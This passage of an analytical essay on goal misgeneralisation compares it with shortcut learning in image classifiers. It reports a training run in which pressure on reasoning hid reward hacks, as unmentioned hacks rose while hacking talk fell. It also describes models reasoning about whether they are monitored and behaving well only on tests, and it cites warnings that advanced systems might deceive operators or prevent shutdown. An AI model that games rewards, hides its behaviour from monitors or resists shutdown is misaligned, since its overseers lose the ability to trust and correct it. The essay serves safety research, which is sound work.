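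Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

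If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks then rose from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to about 80. The behaviour got worse, but someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in such talk, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, since reinforcement learning can make hacks more common whenever they earn reward.

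A penalty on a relevance map can fail in the same way. But researchers calculate a relevance map from outside the network, whereas written reasoning is part of how the model reaches its answer. Training that distorts the reasoning may therefore change the behaviour as well as hide it.

### The case for the analogy

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to classifiers that use unreliable features. In both cases, several rules fit the training data and the training method favours one that is easy to learn. They expect an agent to learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one when the proxy uses simpler features or provides rewards more often. A large, high-contrast watermark has a similar advantage over the shape of a carton.

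The remedies are also similar in that moving the coin and pasting the watermark both work by creating cases where the proxy gives the wrong answer. The same cases can also serve as tests of the repair. The fine-tuning experiments extend the similarity to traits such as a persona or a political leaning, which have no location to mask.

Image classifiers could still identify which hospital a radiograph came from after its visible markers were removed. A proxy goal may likewise depend on many small cues, like those left by a hospital's image processing. Removing one obvious cue, like the hospital's metal token, may then leave the proxy goal in place.

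### The case against it

Developers can see a watermark and paste it into any image without changing the correct label, which gives them clean counterexamples to the shortcut. A proxy goal may have no counterexamples this clean. Suppose developers use people's ratings to train a system to give correct answers, and it instead learns to give answers that people rate highly. The two goals differ only when the raters are wrong, and in those cases the training data reward the proxy. More examples from the same raters don't help, so the developers need a better way to find out which answers are correct.

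A proxy may also matter only in rare situations. If it changes the system's behaviour in one in 100,000 situations, then 10,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A test set with the artifact inserted avoids this problem, but researchers can build one only if they know what triggers the shortcut.

The insertion test assumes that a system behaves the same in tests as it does in use. This is safe to assume for a network that classifies one image at a time. But Apollo Research, a safety lab, has published examples of language models reasoning about whether someone is monitoring them. A system that recognises tests could behave well on all of them and still pursue the proxy goal once deployed. A repair based on test results might then teach it to recognise tests better instead of changing its goal.

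A learned proxy goal can also have worse consequences than a classifier shortcut. A classifier that misreads a radiograph makes one mistake, which may be serious, but an agent with a wrong goal can use all its skills to pursue that goal over many steps. Langosco and colleagues therefore consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, and warn that advanced systems might deceive their operators or prevent a shutdown.

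### Which lessons carry over

The best-supported lesson is to measure behaviour where the proxy and the intended goal differ, rather than rely on a score or an explanation from cases where they agree. The rightward-moving baseline in CoinRun and the silent hacks in Google's run both support this lesson, and neither result depends on the analogy with image classifiers.

There is also direct evidence that varied training can correct a proxy goal, but only from simple games where the developers knew the proxy and could move it at will. It is conjecture that a small share of counterexamples would be enough to correct a large language model whose goal is hard to observe. The maze results are a reason for doubt even in games.

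The evidence on directions is more mixed. The medical-advice experiment suggests that removing a concept from a finished model can damage useful behaviour, and that intervening during fine-tuning does less harm. But a persona that fine-tuning just added may be much easier to isolate than a goal that developed throughout training.

Suppressing one proxy goal might also strengthen another, as covering one shortcut sometimes does in image classifiers, but this is conjecture. In the closest result, misalignment returned after the researchers blocked a labelled direction, but that was the same trait coming back by another route. A direct test would need an agent with two known proxies. For example, the coin could always be at the end of the level and beside a flag during training. Researchers could then randomise one proxy and measure the agent's response to the other.
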